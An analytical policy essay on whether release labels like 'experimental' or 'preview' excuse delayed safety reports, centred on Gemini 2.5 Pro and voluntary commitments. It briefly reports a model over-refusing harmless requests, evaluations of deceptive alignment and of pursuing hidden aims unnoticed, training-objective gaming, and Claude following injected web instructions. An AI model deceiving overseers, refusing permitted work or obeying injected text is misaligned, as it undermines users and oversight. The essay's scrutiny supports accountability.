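# "Preview", "Experimental" and "Beta" Labels as Grounds for Lighter AI Safety Documentation

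## Safety reports and the promises to publish them

AI developers often release strong models labelled "experimental", "preview", "research preview" or "beta", which signals that they consider the product unfinished. Developers also test whether their models are dangerous, for example whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and the larger companies publish their methods and findings as safety documentation. The dispute concerns models that anyone can use and that have such a label but no safety documentation. On 25 March 2025, for example, Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental to everyone free of charge. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, says that the company published its first safety report on the model on 16 April, and that in the meantime a Google manager had explained the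 missing report by pointing to the "experimental" label.

Whether that is a good explanation depends partly on what a safety report is for and partly on what Google and its competitors had already promised to publish.

### Model cards, system cards and framework reports

The oldest form of safety report is the model card, a short document on a model's uses, limits and test results. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper that proposes a more standard format, traces the idea to 2018 and says a model card is meant to explain what a model is for and how to use it responsibly. Google mostly uses this form. In its answers to a questionnaire from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, Google (2025) said its model cards cover known limitations, safety performance and the steps it takes to reduce risk, with some information on training data. It also produces longer technical reports on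 its most advanced models.

A chatbot also includes the standing instructions, filters and tools that the company adds to the model, and these can make the same model more or less dangerous. *Blueprints of Trust* credits Meta with introducing the system card for this reason, on the grounds that risk arises from the interaction of data, model and product. A system card covers the safeguards as well as the model, and it tends to be much longer than a model card. OpenAI and Anthropic normally publish system cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which compares recent documents from five developers, found the most extensive safety testing in OpenAI's material on GPT-5. That testing included attacks on the model by several outside organisations (red-teaming), an assessment of biological risk, cybersecurity stress tests and checks for deception. Anthropic's material on Claude 4.5 was the most detailed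 about the system as a whole, and included studies of the model's inner workings and of cases where it games its training objective.

The terms "model card" and "system card" are a poor guide to what a document contains. Google's model card for Gemini 3 has sections on severe risks that one might expect only in a system card, and journalists use the two terms interchangeably. A published card may also contain little safety information. The *AI Transparency Atlas* compared 100 model cards and found that technical categories were present more than 90% of the time, while the categories that matter most for safety were often present less than 50% of the time.

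A framework report is narrower. It gives the results of testing a particular model against the developer's safety framework, a policy that sets in advance what level of dangerous ability would call for stronger protection. Several developers have written one. Google's, the Frontier Safety Framework, sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, including one set for misuse by people and another for deceptive alignment, where a model appears to go along with its developers while pursuing something else. Google runs "early warning evaluations" on its models, each with an alert threshold set below the critical level to flag a model that might reach that level before the next round of tests. Testers give the model extra tools and software during these evaluations, because otherwise they would underestimate what people will later build with it. If a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google's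 planned responses include tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) and filters that detect and block misuse.

A company may publish the results of tests under its safety framework in a separate document. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the example of Google DeepMind's 2025 framework report on Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic includes the results of tests under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in the system card. So an outsider who wants to know how close a model came to a dangerous threshold has to look in different places for different companies, and for some models will find nothing.

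### What outsiders cannot check without a report

Businesses that build on a model read these documents to judge the risk they are taking on, and researchers, journalists and governments read them too. Anyone with an account can learn some of what these readers want to know by questioning a public model, but only with its safeguards switched on. A refusal shows that the safeguard worked that time, but not what the model could do for someone who got around it.

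Biological risk is the clearest example. By the spring of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned that their models were close to being able to help malicious people build biological weapons. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* pointed out that Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposedly better than those models. Nobody outside Google could tell whether it was also more dangerous. Google said it had tested the model before release, and that may well have been true, but without the results readers could not tell whether the model had passed comfortably or had come near a threshold and Google had judged it acceptable anyway.

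Outsiders also could not tell who had done the testing. For *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) asked whether Google had submitted the model to the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart, but got no answer to that question. Google had given the UK institute earlier Gemini models to evaluate.

Readers of a safety report still have to trust the developer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes several levels of disclosure to outside evaluators. At the lowest level, a developer lists its safeguards and gives yes-or-no statements about its internal results. If it also describes its methods, evaluators can interpret the results and see their limits. They need full transcripts of the tests to verify what the developer reported and catch mistaken methods, but transcripts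 might contain hazardous information, so a developer may need to redact them or restrict who sees them. Published cards usually fall in the middle of this range. They still put the developer's claims on record, so an evaluator or a reporter can later compare them with other evidence.

### The three voluntary promises

Companies made three sets of public promises about this kind of reporting before Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Ee and O’Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

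The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, followed on 30 October 2023 with its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (date from the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems*, 2023). The code is guidance for any organisation that develops advanced AI and has no fixed list of signatories, but Nolan and Kahn count Google among the companies that committed to follow it.

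The Frontier AI Safety Commitments date from the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names sixteen signatories, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which was not part of the White House group. The UK government added more organisations in February 2025, according to its landing page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute puts the total at 20. The quotations below come from an unofficial copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, also titled *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) quotes the passages on risk assessment and public transparency in the same words.

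| Promise | Models covered | What companies publish | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" | "reports for all new significant model public releases within scope" | No date for the report |
| G7 code, October 2023 | "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems" | "transparency reports" for "all new significant releases" | Reports to stay "up-to-date"; no date for the first one |
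| Seoul, May 2024, in AGORA's copy | Models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" | "public transparency on the implementation of" the other commitments | Risk assessment "before deploying that model or system"; no date for publishing it |

All three promises define their scope by how capable a model is. The White House wording is the hardest to apply because "current" could mean July 2023 or the day of a later release. The text gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of the frontier. If the frontier stays fixed there, the promise covers nearly every leading model since then. If it moves, the promise covers only a model that beats everything already on the market, and a company could release a strong second-place model without having to publish a report. The difference hardly matters for Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Google advertised it as leading common benchmarks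 "by meaningful margins" and Nolan and Kahn judged it almost certainly in scope, but it could matter for other labelled models. The Seoul definition avoids the problem by including models that match the best.

The White House and G7 texts both call for a published report on each significant release, covering safety evaluations, limitations that affect appropriate use, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. The White House text lets companies withhold findings on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose. The G7 text adds risks to human rights and calls for reports that are clear enough for the people who deploy and use a system, who are harder to write for than other AI researchers.

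The Seoul text is looser about documents and has no sentence that requires a report for each model. The best practices that signatories affirm do include publicly reporting "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", a phrase that appears almost word for word in the two earlier texts. Companies also promise transparency about how they carry out their risk assessments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. In those cases they should still share the details with trusted actors such as their home governments. Finally, they promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their models, which the White House and G7 passages on public reports do not include. The words "if at all" mean that a company that used no external testers could comply by saying so,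 but saying nothing would be harder to reconcile with the promise.

Google has been vague about how its reports relate to its model releases. The OECD questionnaire, which is used to monitor how companies apply the G7 code, included a question about how reports reflect new significant releases. In its answer of 22 April 2025, Google pointed to its annual progress reports on responsible AI, which are of little use to someone deciding whether to rely on a model released a week ago. It also said that it publishes model cards and technical reports "regularly".

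None of the three texts sets a deadline for a model's report. The White House text comes closest. Its introduction gives companies a duty to make sure that products are safe "before introducing them to the public" and explains that this means testing them and making the results public, which suggests publication by the time of release. The numbered commitment on reports has no such wording, however, and a company could fairly reply that it signed up only to the numbered commitments. Under the G7 code, testing should happen before deployment and reports should include the test results, so at least some of the material for a report ought to exist on release day. At Seoul, the companies tied only the risk assessment to the time before deployment, and the one deadline in that text is for the general safety frameworks, which were due by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

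A company that publishes three weeks late has therefore missed no deadline. Whether it has broken its promise is a separate question, and Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged was "inaccurate". All three promises are voluntary, so breaking them carries no penalty. The companies meant the White House commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The newest voluntary text is an accord that six companies and President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 on what they call super intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises it as internal controls, audits and board oversight. In the fuller description in Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the auditors and internal teams report to a committee of the company's board, and nothing obliges a company to publish a report on a model.

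None of the three earlier texts contains the words "experimental", "preview" or "beta". The White House commitment on reports applies to "public releases" and the Seoul commitment on risk assessment applies to "deploying", but neither text defines its term. The G7 code comes closest to distinguishing between stages, since it calls for reports to include red-teaming results on a system's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". But that phrase describes the purpose of the tests, and the duty to report applies to significant releases of any kind, so the wording gives only weak support to a developer who argues that an experimental model is still in development and needs no report yet.

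The G7 says organisations should follow its code in a way "commensurate to the risks", which would support a shorter report on a less dangerous model, whatever its name. The Seoul text also allows a company to change its approach over time, provided that it explains the change and its reasons in public updates. An exemption for experimental models would have to rest on the claim that opening one to the public does not yet count as releasing or deploying it, and whether that is true depends on what developers mean by the label.

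## What "experimental", "preview", "research preview" and "beta" mean

Google defines its release labels in the documentation for the Gemini API, the interface that programmers use to build Gemini models into their own software. Google lists three main stages there: experimental, preview and stable. Stable is its word for general availability (GA), the stage at which a developer treats a product as finished and supports it fully. These were the rules in October 2026:

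| Label | Production use | Billing and rate limits | Changes and withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Typically unsuitable | Tighter limits | Availability can change; no notice period |
| Preview | Allowed | Usually paid; limits may be tighter | At least two weeks' notice |
| Stable | Recommended for most apps | Standard limits | Models "usually don't change" |

"Production use" means putting a model into a live product that customers depend on. A rate limit caps how many requests a developer can send in a given time. Developers who build on an experimental model accept that it could be withdrawn without notice, while those who build on a preview should get two weeks to switch to another model.

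Google also offers "latest" model names, which point to the newest model of a given type, whatever its label. On 21 January 2026 Google pointed the "latest" Pro name to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so software using that name then ran on a preview, even if its developer had never chosen one.

Google Cloud, which sells to businesses, also ties support to the label. Google makes no commitments on technical support or service levels, such as uptime, for previews. Unless it states otherwise, previews are intended only for test environments, and they last about six months on average. A generally available (GA) product is open to all customers, ready for production and covered by a service-level agreement where one applies. Google's deprecation policy, which governs how it withdraws cloud services, doesn't cover anything that hasn't reached GA.

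Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* allow customers to use preview products only for "evaluation and testing purposes" and bar them from disclosing the output to third parties, unless Google agrees in writing. But Google exempts more than a dozen named products, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, when customers use them on its main AI platform for businesses. Advice to individual customers can be more cautious than the documentation. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Vu_Thanh_Tung asked about using that preview in a system for clients, and the reply recommended that businesses consider stable models.

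Most of this matters little to someone who chats with Gemini in the free app, because they have no service agreement to lose and no software to migrate. They see only a word next to the model's name, and might gather from it that the model is new and could change or make mistakes.

### What the definitions leave out

Google's definitions of the labels do not concern danger. Google does not say that experimental or preview models have been through fewer safety tests or are awaiting test results, or that stable models have passed more tests. When Google Cloud calls a preview "ready for testing by customers", it means that customers can check whether the product works for them.

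The contract terms have the same gap. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) warns customers that its services "include experimental technology" and may produce inaccurate or offensive content. This warning and the ban on bypassing safety features apply to every service under the terms, including stable models. A passage on models that control robots discusses physical harm and the limits of Google's testing. It applies to all such models, whatever their label, because Google has not tested them with every make of robot.

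The best support for a link between label and safety is in an older description, Google's *Experimental models* from October 2024. Google said it released these models to gather feedback, get updates to programmers quickly, and "highlight the pace of innovation happening at Google". It added that what it learned from these releases informed how it released models more widely. Some of those lessons could be about safety, so an experimental release could in principle be one step in a careful rollout. But Google made these models available to all users of the API, so the feedback already came from the general public.

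In April 2025, a Google manager pointed to the "experimental" label to explain a missing safety report, but users could not have found that meaning in Google's published definition. Google may well have had an internal rule tying the report to the release stage, but nobody outside the company could have learned of it from the documentation.

Google's own wording also bears on whether an experimental model counts as released, which matters because the voluntary White House commitment on reports covers "public releases". Google wrote in its release notes on 25 March 2025 that it had "released" Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, "a public experimental Gemini model". A defender of Google could cite *Model versions and lifecycle*, a Google Cloud page from May 2025, in which Google defines a stable model as a "publicly released version" that it supports for production use. That definition doesn't rule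 out other kinds of public release, though, and the release notes refer to the model in dispute. The notes are for programmers, so they can't settle what Google meant when it signed a policy document, but they make it harder to argue that the model had not been released at all.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

Other developers use similar words with similar legal effects. OpenAI's service terms group alpha, preview, early-access and beta services together. OpenAI provides these services "as is", without warranties, and excludes them from its promises to cover customers against certain legal claims. As at Google, customers have less protection if a service breaks or is withdrawn.

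"Research preview" is mostly an OpenAI and Anthropic term. OpenAI made it familiar in November 2022, when it released ChatGPT for free to get users' feedback on the system's strengths and weaknesses. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5 under the same label, but at first only to programmers and subscribers on its most expensive plan. Readers can infer from the label that the developer wants feedback, but not how widely the model is available. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025 without releasing a finished version there.

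Anthropic often attaches "beta" to a feature of a model. In October 2024 it released a public beta of computer use, which lets Claude operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the cursor. It warned programmers about the risks, including that Claude might follow malicious instructions hidden in web pages. But those risks came from what the feature does, so Anthropic would have had the same reason to warn about them in a finished product. xAI, by contrast, called a whole flagship model a beta when it released Grok 3 in February 2025.

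### How Google's meanings changed

Google's rules for previews were once stricter. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), which took effect on 14 May 2024, banned customers from using any service identified as "Preview" in production. In October 2024, Google described experimental models as "available in Preview" and therefore not for production use. The menu in AI Studio, Google's tool for trying out models, also showed them as "Preview". An experimental model was then a kind of preview, and Google could replace one with another without notice and did not guarantee that any would become stable. Google still used the same wording on 9 March 2025, about two weeks before it made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental available.

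Google began using the two labels differently on 4 April 2025, when it released a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with billing switched on and kept the experimental version on its free tier. Both versions had "03-25" in their names, which suggests that they were the same model and that the difference was commercial. The Gemini app kept the "experimental" label for another month. 9to5Google (2025) reported in May that the app had switched to "preview" and took this as a sign that the models were closer to launch, but Google told the site that these were just name changes.

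Google then relaxed its advice on production use. It had earlier warned that a preview model "may not be suitable for production use", according to a copy of the page hosted by Apidog, a company that makes tools for programmers. By July 2026 Google described a preview model as one "which may be used for production". The terms of 23 March 2026 also no longer contained the contractual ban.

If a government or company had decided in October 2024 that previews needed lighter safety documentation because nobody was supposed to build live products on them, that reason would have stopped applying to Google's models less than two years later. The exemption would still have been in force. Google needed nobody's agreement to make the change, since it can revise its own product terms at any time.

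Software companies were stretching such labels long before chatbots. Traditionally, a company shows an early version to a few testers, opens a nearly finished "beta" to more people, and drops the label when the product is ready. Google (2014) followed this pattern in its launch stages for cloud products, where a small group of selected customers could get early access and a beta had all its features but might still have open problems. Google applied the label more loosely to its consumer email service, Gmail, which it launched as a beta in April 2004, at first by invitation, and opened to everyone in 2007. It removed the word only in July 2009, when tens of millions of people were using Gmail, and explained that large businesses did not like to run on software that sounded as if it were still on trial. Gmail's long beta did little harm, because few people decided how much to trust their email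 by that word. But if a company treats the label as a reason to publish safety documentation later, the documentation is delayed for as long as the beta lasts.

### Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google released Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 18 November 2025 and described it as its state-of-the-art model for reasoning. On 26 February 2026 it announced that it would shut the model down, and it did so on 9 March, 111 days after launch, without ever releasing a stable version. It redirected the old name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which it had released on 19 February.

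Google gave users 11 days' notice before shutting down Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In the replies to Google's *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a developer pointed out that Google's documentation promised at least two weeks and asked for a delay until 12 March, but Google kept to its date. Others complained that the new model was slower, often unavailable, or worse at fiction and Japanese. These are annoyed users' impressions, and Google presumably had measurements showing the new model was better at most things. Still, people were relying on a model for real work that Google could withdraw within weeks.

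Gemini 3.1 Pro has kept the same kind of label for longer. According to TechInformed (2026), Google released it to consumers, programmers and businesses on the same day and charged programmers $2 per million input tokens (small pieces of text that the model reads) for prompts of ordinary length. In October 2026 programmers could still get it only as "gemini-3.1-pro-preview". Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies Google's announcements, lists neither a stable version nor a shutdown notice up to 12 November. By then the model had been in preview for 266 days, well beyond the six-month average that Google Cloud gives.

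In June 2026 Google recommended Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the replacement for the stable Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Gemini deprecations*, its list of models due for withdrawal. Developers in the forum thread *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro* had already asked Google which stable models they should move to, since the newer ones were all previews. In November 2026 Google announced that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would instead go to a stable model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 1 December.

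A stable label does not reliably mean that a model will last long, either. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash as generally available on 13 August 2026 and replaced it with Gemini 3.8 Flash 56 days later, on 8 October. Gemini 3 Pro was in preview for twice as long.

The two Pro models were not the only ones that missed the stable stage. Google's June 2026 list has six previews in its main table of Gemini 3 models, and together with the later release notes it shows what became of each:

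| Preview model | Preview opened | Stable version | Days from preview to stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | None; shut down 9 March 2026 | Never |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 20 November 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 189 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | None by 12 November 2026 | Not yet |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | None by 12 November 2026 | Not yet |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 26 February 2026 | 28 May 2026 | 91 |
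| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 March 2026 | 7 May 2026 | 65 |

Only two image generators and the smallest, cheapest text model became stable. The most capable general-purpose models, which are the main subject of safety reports, stayed in preview or disappeared.

Suppose a rule required developers to produce a safety report only when a model reached general availability. Google would never have had to produce one for Gemini 3 Pro, and by mid-November 2026 it would not yet have had to produce one for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google did publish safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but this rule would not have required them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the report would have been due on 17 June 2025, when Google released the stable version, 84 days after it opened the experimental version to the public.

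A report on the eventual finished model would not cover the previews before it, even if each preview is seen as a draft of its successor. The next top model that Google did call generally available was Gemini 4 Argon, on 13 October 2026, nearly eleven months after Gemini 3 Pro opened. A report on Argon would describe a different, more capable model, and it would reach Gemini 3 Pro's users long after their model was gone. It also could not show how dangerous Gemini 3 Pro had been, since a new model can have both new abilities and new safeguards.

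There is no sign that Google kept these models in preview to avoid writing reports, and the documents it published for Gemini 3 Pro suggest otherwise. A simpler explanation is that Google was improving its models so quickly that it preferred replacing a preview to finishing it. Whatever the motive, the rule would have had the same result, because it lets the developer decide when, if ever, a report is due. The rule would have worked as intended for Gemini 4 Argon and the two Gemini 4 models that followed in November, since Google called all three generally available when it released them in the API.

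## Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental: a label given as the reason for a missing report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety documentation for the model 22 days later. Nine days after the release, a Google manager gave the "experimental" label as the reason for the missing documentation. By then hundreds of millions of people could use the model, and the next day Google began selling the same version under a different label.

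### The first ten days

Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Kavukcuoglu (2025), announced the model in *Gemini 2.5*, calling it Google's most intelligent and comparing it with competitors on tests of maths, science and coding. It was immediately available to programmers in AI Studio and to subscribers to Gemini Advanced, the paid version of the Gemini app. He promised prices within weeks, which would allow "scaled production use". He wrote nothing about safety tests. Transformer pointed this out within days and asked Google for comment, but received no reply before publishing.

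By 28 March (day 3), Google (2025) had opened the model to everyone with the Gemini app in Workspace, its office software for businesses and schools. On 29 March (day 4), it opened the model to all users of the free app, with tighter usage limits than subscribers had. According to Android Central's *Google is gifting its best AI model yet*, the company wrote on X that "the team is sprinting" and that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

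TIME puts the number of free users at "hundreds of millions", which counts everyone who could choose the model, and fewer will have done so. Still, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it the company's "most in demand" model in early April, according to The Decoder.

Google first publicly answered questions about the missing report on 2 April (day 8). A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn of Fortune that the model had gone through "pre-release testing", including tests during development and "assurance evaluations". Google uses the latter term for tests by staff outside the team that builds the model. The spokesperson also said that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". In Fortune's account, the spokesperson did not mention the experimental label.

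On 3 April (day 9), Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was experimental, and that Google had already run safety tests. By TIME's account, she said that Google uses experimental releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before a production launch, and that it would publish the card at that point.

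Doshi's account is partly an argument about when a report should be due and partly a description of what Google was doing. The description fits badly with the previous five days, during which Google removed the limit on who could use the model, though it still capped how much each free user could do. Doshi may have had those caps in mind, or the plan for a limited release may have changed when the model proved popular.

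On 4 April (day 10) Google began selling a "preview" version to programmers. A week after Doshi's interview, Google had still not published a report. Fortune published its story on 9 April.

### What Google published, and when

Google then published three editions of one model card in a little over three weeks:

| Date | Day | Length | Results on severe risks | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
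| 16 April | 22 | 8 pages with the cover | None | Not mentioned |
| 28 April | 34 | 17 pages, by TIME's count | Yes | Mentioned but not named |
| 9 May | 45 | 18 pages with the cover | Yes, with some new tests on a newer preview | Mentioned but not named |

Fortune reported that the first edition was six pages long, and TIME reported eight. The document has a cover and seven numbered pages, and less than half of it is about safety.

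That first edition, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), described the training data in general terms, compared benchmark scores with those of competitors, and listed the kinds of safety test Google had run "prior to release". These included attacks by specialist human testers, automated attacks, assurance evaluations and tests under the Frontier Safety Framework. An internal council had reviewed the results and made the release decisions.

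Google gave figures for only some of the automated tests, and each figure was a change relative to Gemini 1.5 Pro 002, a model from September 2024. Readers could therefore see that the new model broke Google's content rules less often than the older one, but not how often it broke them. The card included no results from the human testers or the framework tests, so critics still had no answer to the question they had been asking about biological weapons since March. It also didn't discuss fairness and bias, which Google had promised in the 2023 White House commitments to cover.

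Google said the model's main safety limitations were "over-refusals and tone", meaning that it sometimes turned down harmless requests and could come across as preachy. Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon", and a detailed technical report once per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available. So by mid-April Google had a written rule that tied the technical report to the release stage, but the rule did not cover the model card that Doshi had been asked about.

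Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" in a thread on X. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported his view that the lack of results suggested Google had not finished its safety testing before the release and still had not. He also offered a more charitable possibility, that Google had a new policy of holding back results until a model reached all users. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached all users of the free app on 29 March, so that policy would have required a report more than two weeks earlier.

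Bankston also worried about the phrase "once per model family". Developers often train a finished model further for a particular use, such as coding or cybersecurity, and the result can behave quite differently from the original. If Google wrote one full report per family, it might never report on the adapted versions.

### The results in the longer card

Google added the framework results on 28 April (day 34). It revised the card again on 9 May and marked most of the new passages as updates. Much of the unmarked text therefore presumably dates from April.

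The most important finding was about hacking. The May edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said the March model had reached the alert threshold for one of the company's critical levels. A model reaches that level when it can cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack by a factor of ten or more. The March model had not reached it, but Google thought a revision within the next few months might. The company said it was responding with more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

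Google based this on two sets of hacking challenges. The older set required the model to break into simulated servers and find hidden information. It solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones, where "hard" meant the level of an experienced security professional. The newer set tested skills that real attacks require, such as gathering information on a target and staying hidden, and the model solved 4 of 12 hard challenges. The scores support Google's view that the model was well short of an expert, and they help explain why the company wanted to test again soon.

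Google's experts found that the model answered questions about biological, radiological and nuclear weapons more accurately and in more detail than its predecessors, "potentially lowering barriers" for attackers with few resources. But they judged that it did not consistently get such people past the hardest steps. The model was further from the critical levels in machine-learning research and deception. It passed 2 of 5 tests of its ability to pursue a hidden aim unnoticed, and 2 of 11 tests of its ability to understand and act on its own situation.

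None of these results showed that Google should have withheld the model. By its own standards, Google had found a warning sign but no breach. But 12 days earlier it had told readers that the model's main safety limitations were a preachy tone and too many refusals, and the public had been using the model for 34 days without knowing that it had triggered one of Google's own warnings. A company deciding how quickly to fix security holes in its software could have used that information.

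The longer card also showed how much a reader depends on the way a company measures safety. Google published figures for the same March model against the same older model in both editions (changes in percentage points; for the first three rows, a bigger fall is better):

| Automated test | 16 April | 9 May |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking content rules, text prompts | −3.6 | −7.0 |
| Breaking content rules, several languages | −2.1 | −2.1 |
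| Breaking content rules, image prompts | −4.2 | −0.8 |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7 | +5.7 |
| Following instructions while staying safe | +12.6 | +4.3 |

Google explained that it had improved the tests and that the new figures were not comparable with those in earlier cards. Improving the tests was reasonable, but as a result most of the model's apparent advantage in handling images and about two-thirds of its advantage in following instructions disappeared within a month. Because Google never gave the underlying rates, nobody outside the company could work out which edition of the card was more accurate.

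### Were the tests finished before the release?

Google's spokesperson on 2 April, Doshi on 3 April, and the first model card all said that Google tested the model before releasing it. No outsider has confirmed or disproved this.

There is little reason to doubt that Google ran the ordinary content tests. Google said it runs assurance evaluations on all models to decide whether to release them, and skipping them for its flagship would have been odd.

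The timing of the framework tests is less clear, because neither model card gives their dates. The spokesperson's statement on 2 April covered development tests and assurance evaluations, and Fortune's account of it does not mention the framework tests. Google listed them in the first card among the work it had done "prior to release", but dropped that phrase from the corresponding passage in the May edition. The change could be just editing, since the later card also covered a newer model. Google also wrote in May that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Its framework calls for tests at regular intervals and after unusually large jumps in ability, so Google could have released Gemini 2.5 based on the Gemini 2.0 results.

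Either Google had all the results on 25 March and had only to write them up and decide to publish, or it released the model before it knew that a hacking threshold had been reached. In both cases, the word "experimental" describes Google's decision about publication, not an obstacle to publishing.

### The finished version and the technical report

Google released two more previews, on 6 May and 5 June, before the stable version on 17 June (day 84). It updated the card for the May preview within three days. The update took much less work than a new report because Google reused most of the March results. It reasoned that a slightly newer version was unlikely to reach the critical levels in areas where the March model had stayed below the alert thresholds. That reasoning did not apply to hacking, so Google repeated some of the hacking tests and again found the model below the critical level.

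The technical report was out by 26 June (day 93), when the *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (Google, 2025) cited it. In that card, Google repeated that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of the company's critical levels. By 27 June Google (2025) had also revised the Pro card to cover the stable version.

Journalists and Google could measure the wait for this report from different releases. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, wrote that the report appeared months after the full version, which is right if the model is considered released in March. If the stable version counts as the release, the report took at most nine days, and Google kept the promise it made in April.

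### Outside testers and the open letter

In the longer card, Google said that "third party external testers" had examined whether the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It published its own results but did not name the testers or publish theirs. Google also said that it did not run its own open-ended expert assessments for chemical weapons and that its outside testers covered chemistry, so the public saw no findings from the most thorough testing in that area.

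PauseAI's central complaint is that the later technical reports did not name the testers either, or disclose whether any government had taken part. It argues that Google broke the spirit of its promise at Seoul to assess risks before deployment, and explicitly broke the promise to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments are involved.

On 29 August 2025 (day 157) PauseAI's British branch published an open letter to Google DeepMind, signed by 60 members of the UK parliament from several parties. They included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Baroness Kidron. The signatories accused Google of a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitments and asked it to:

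- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- publish safety reports on a set timetable for all future releases;
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and say when they did so.

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the campaigners were also concerned about apparent violations by other companies, but had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London.

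Google rejected the accusation. A spokesperson said the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made at Seoul, and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI [the AI Security Institute] and other third-party testers". Google also gave TIME details it had not given Fortune in April. It had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute and with a group of outside experts that included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but the institute received the model only after its release on 25 March.

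This addressed much of the complaint about secrecy, but it came five months late and through a magazine. It also meant the British government's testers could not have influenced the decision to give the public access to the model. Under the Seoul text, companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", so Google could release a model without one and still comply with the wording.

If an experimental release does not count as deployment and the model was only deployed in June, the institute might have tested it before deployment, depending on when it received the model. Google did not make that argument in its published statements to TIME and Fortune, which are about its testing and commitments in general. By August it no longer seemed to be relying on the word "experimental".

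### The same model under two labels

The sale of a "preview" on 4 April offers an unusually clean way to test the explanation Google had given the day before. In Google's *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro*, the company said it was moving the model to public preview to make it available to more developers, with higher usage limits. Willison, in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview pricing*, set out the differences for programmers:

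| | Experimental | Preview (lowest paid tier) |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | Free | $1.25 for prompts up to 200,000 tokens |
| Requests per minute | 5 | 150 |
| Requests per day | 25 | 1,000 |
| Google uses customers' data to improve its products | Yes | No |

None of these differences relates to how dangerous the model was. Google's cards make it almost certain that the two versions were the same model, as their similar names already suggested. The April card has "Preview" in its title, but its benchmark scores come from the experimental version. In a footnote to the May edition, Google explained that the model it had previously called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" would now be "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)".

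The experimental label evidently did not prevent Google from publishing a report. The report appeared 12 days after the label changed to "preview", and it described the experimental version too. If the label had been the reason for the missing report, we would expect the report to appear when the label changed and to cover only the preview. The Gemini app kept showing the "experimental" label until May, so for several weeks its users had an experimental model with a published report.

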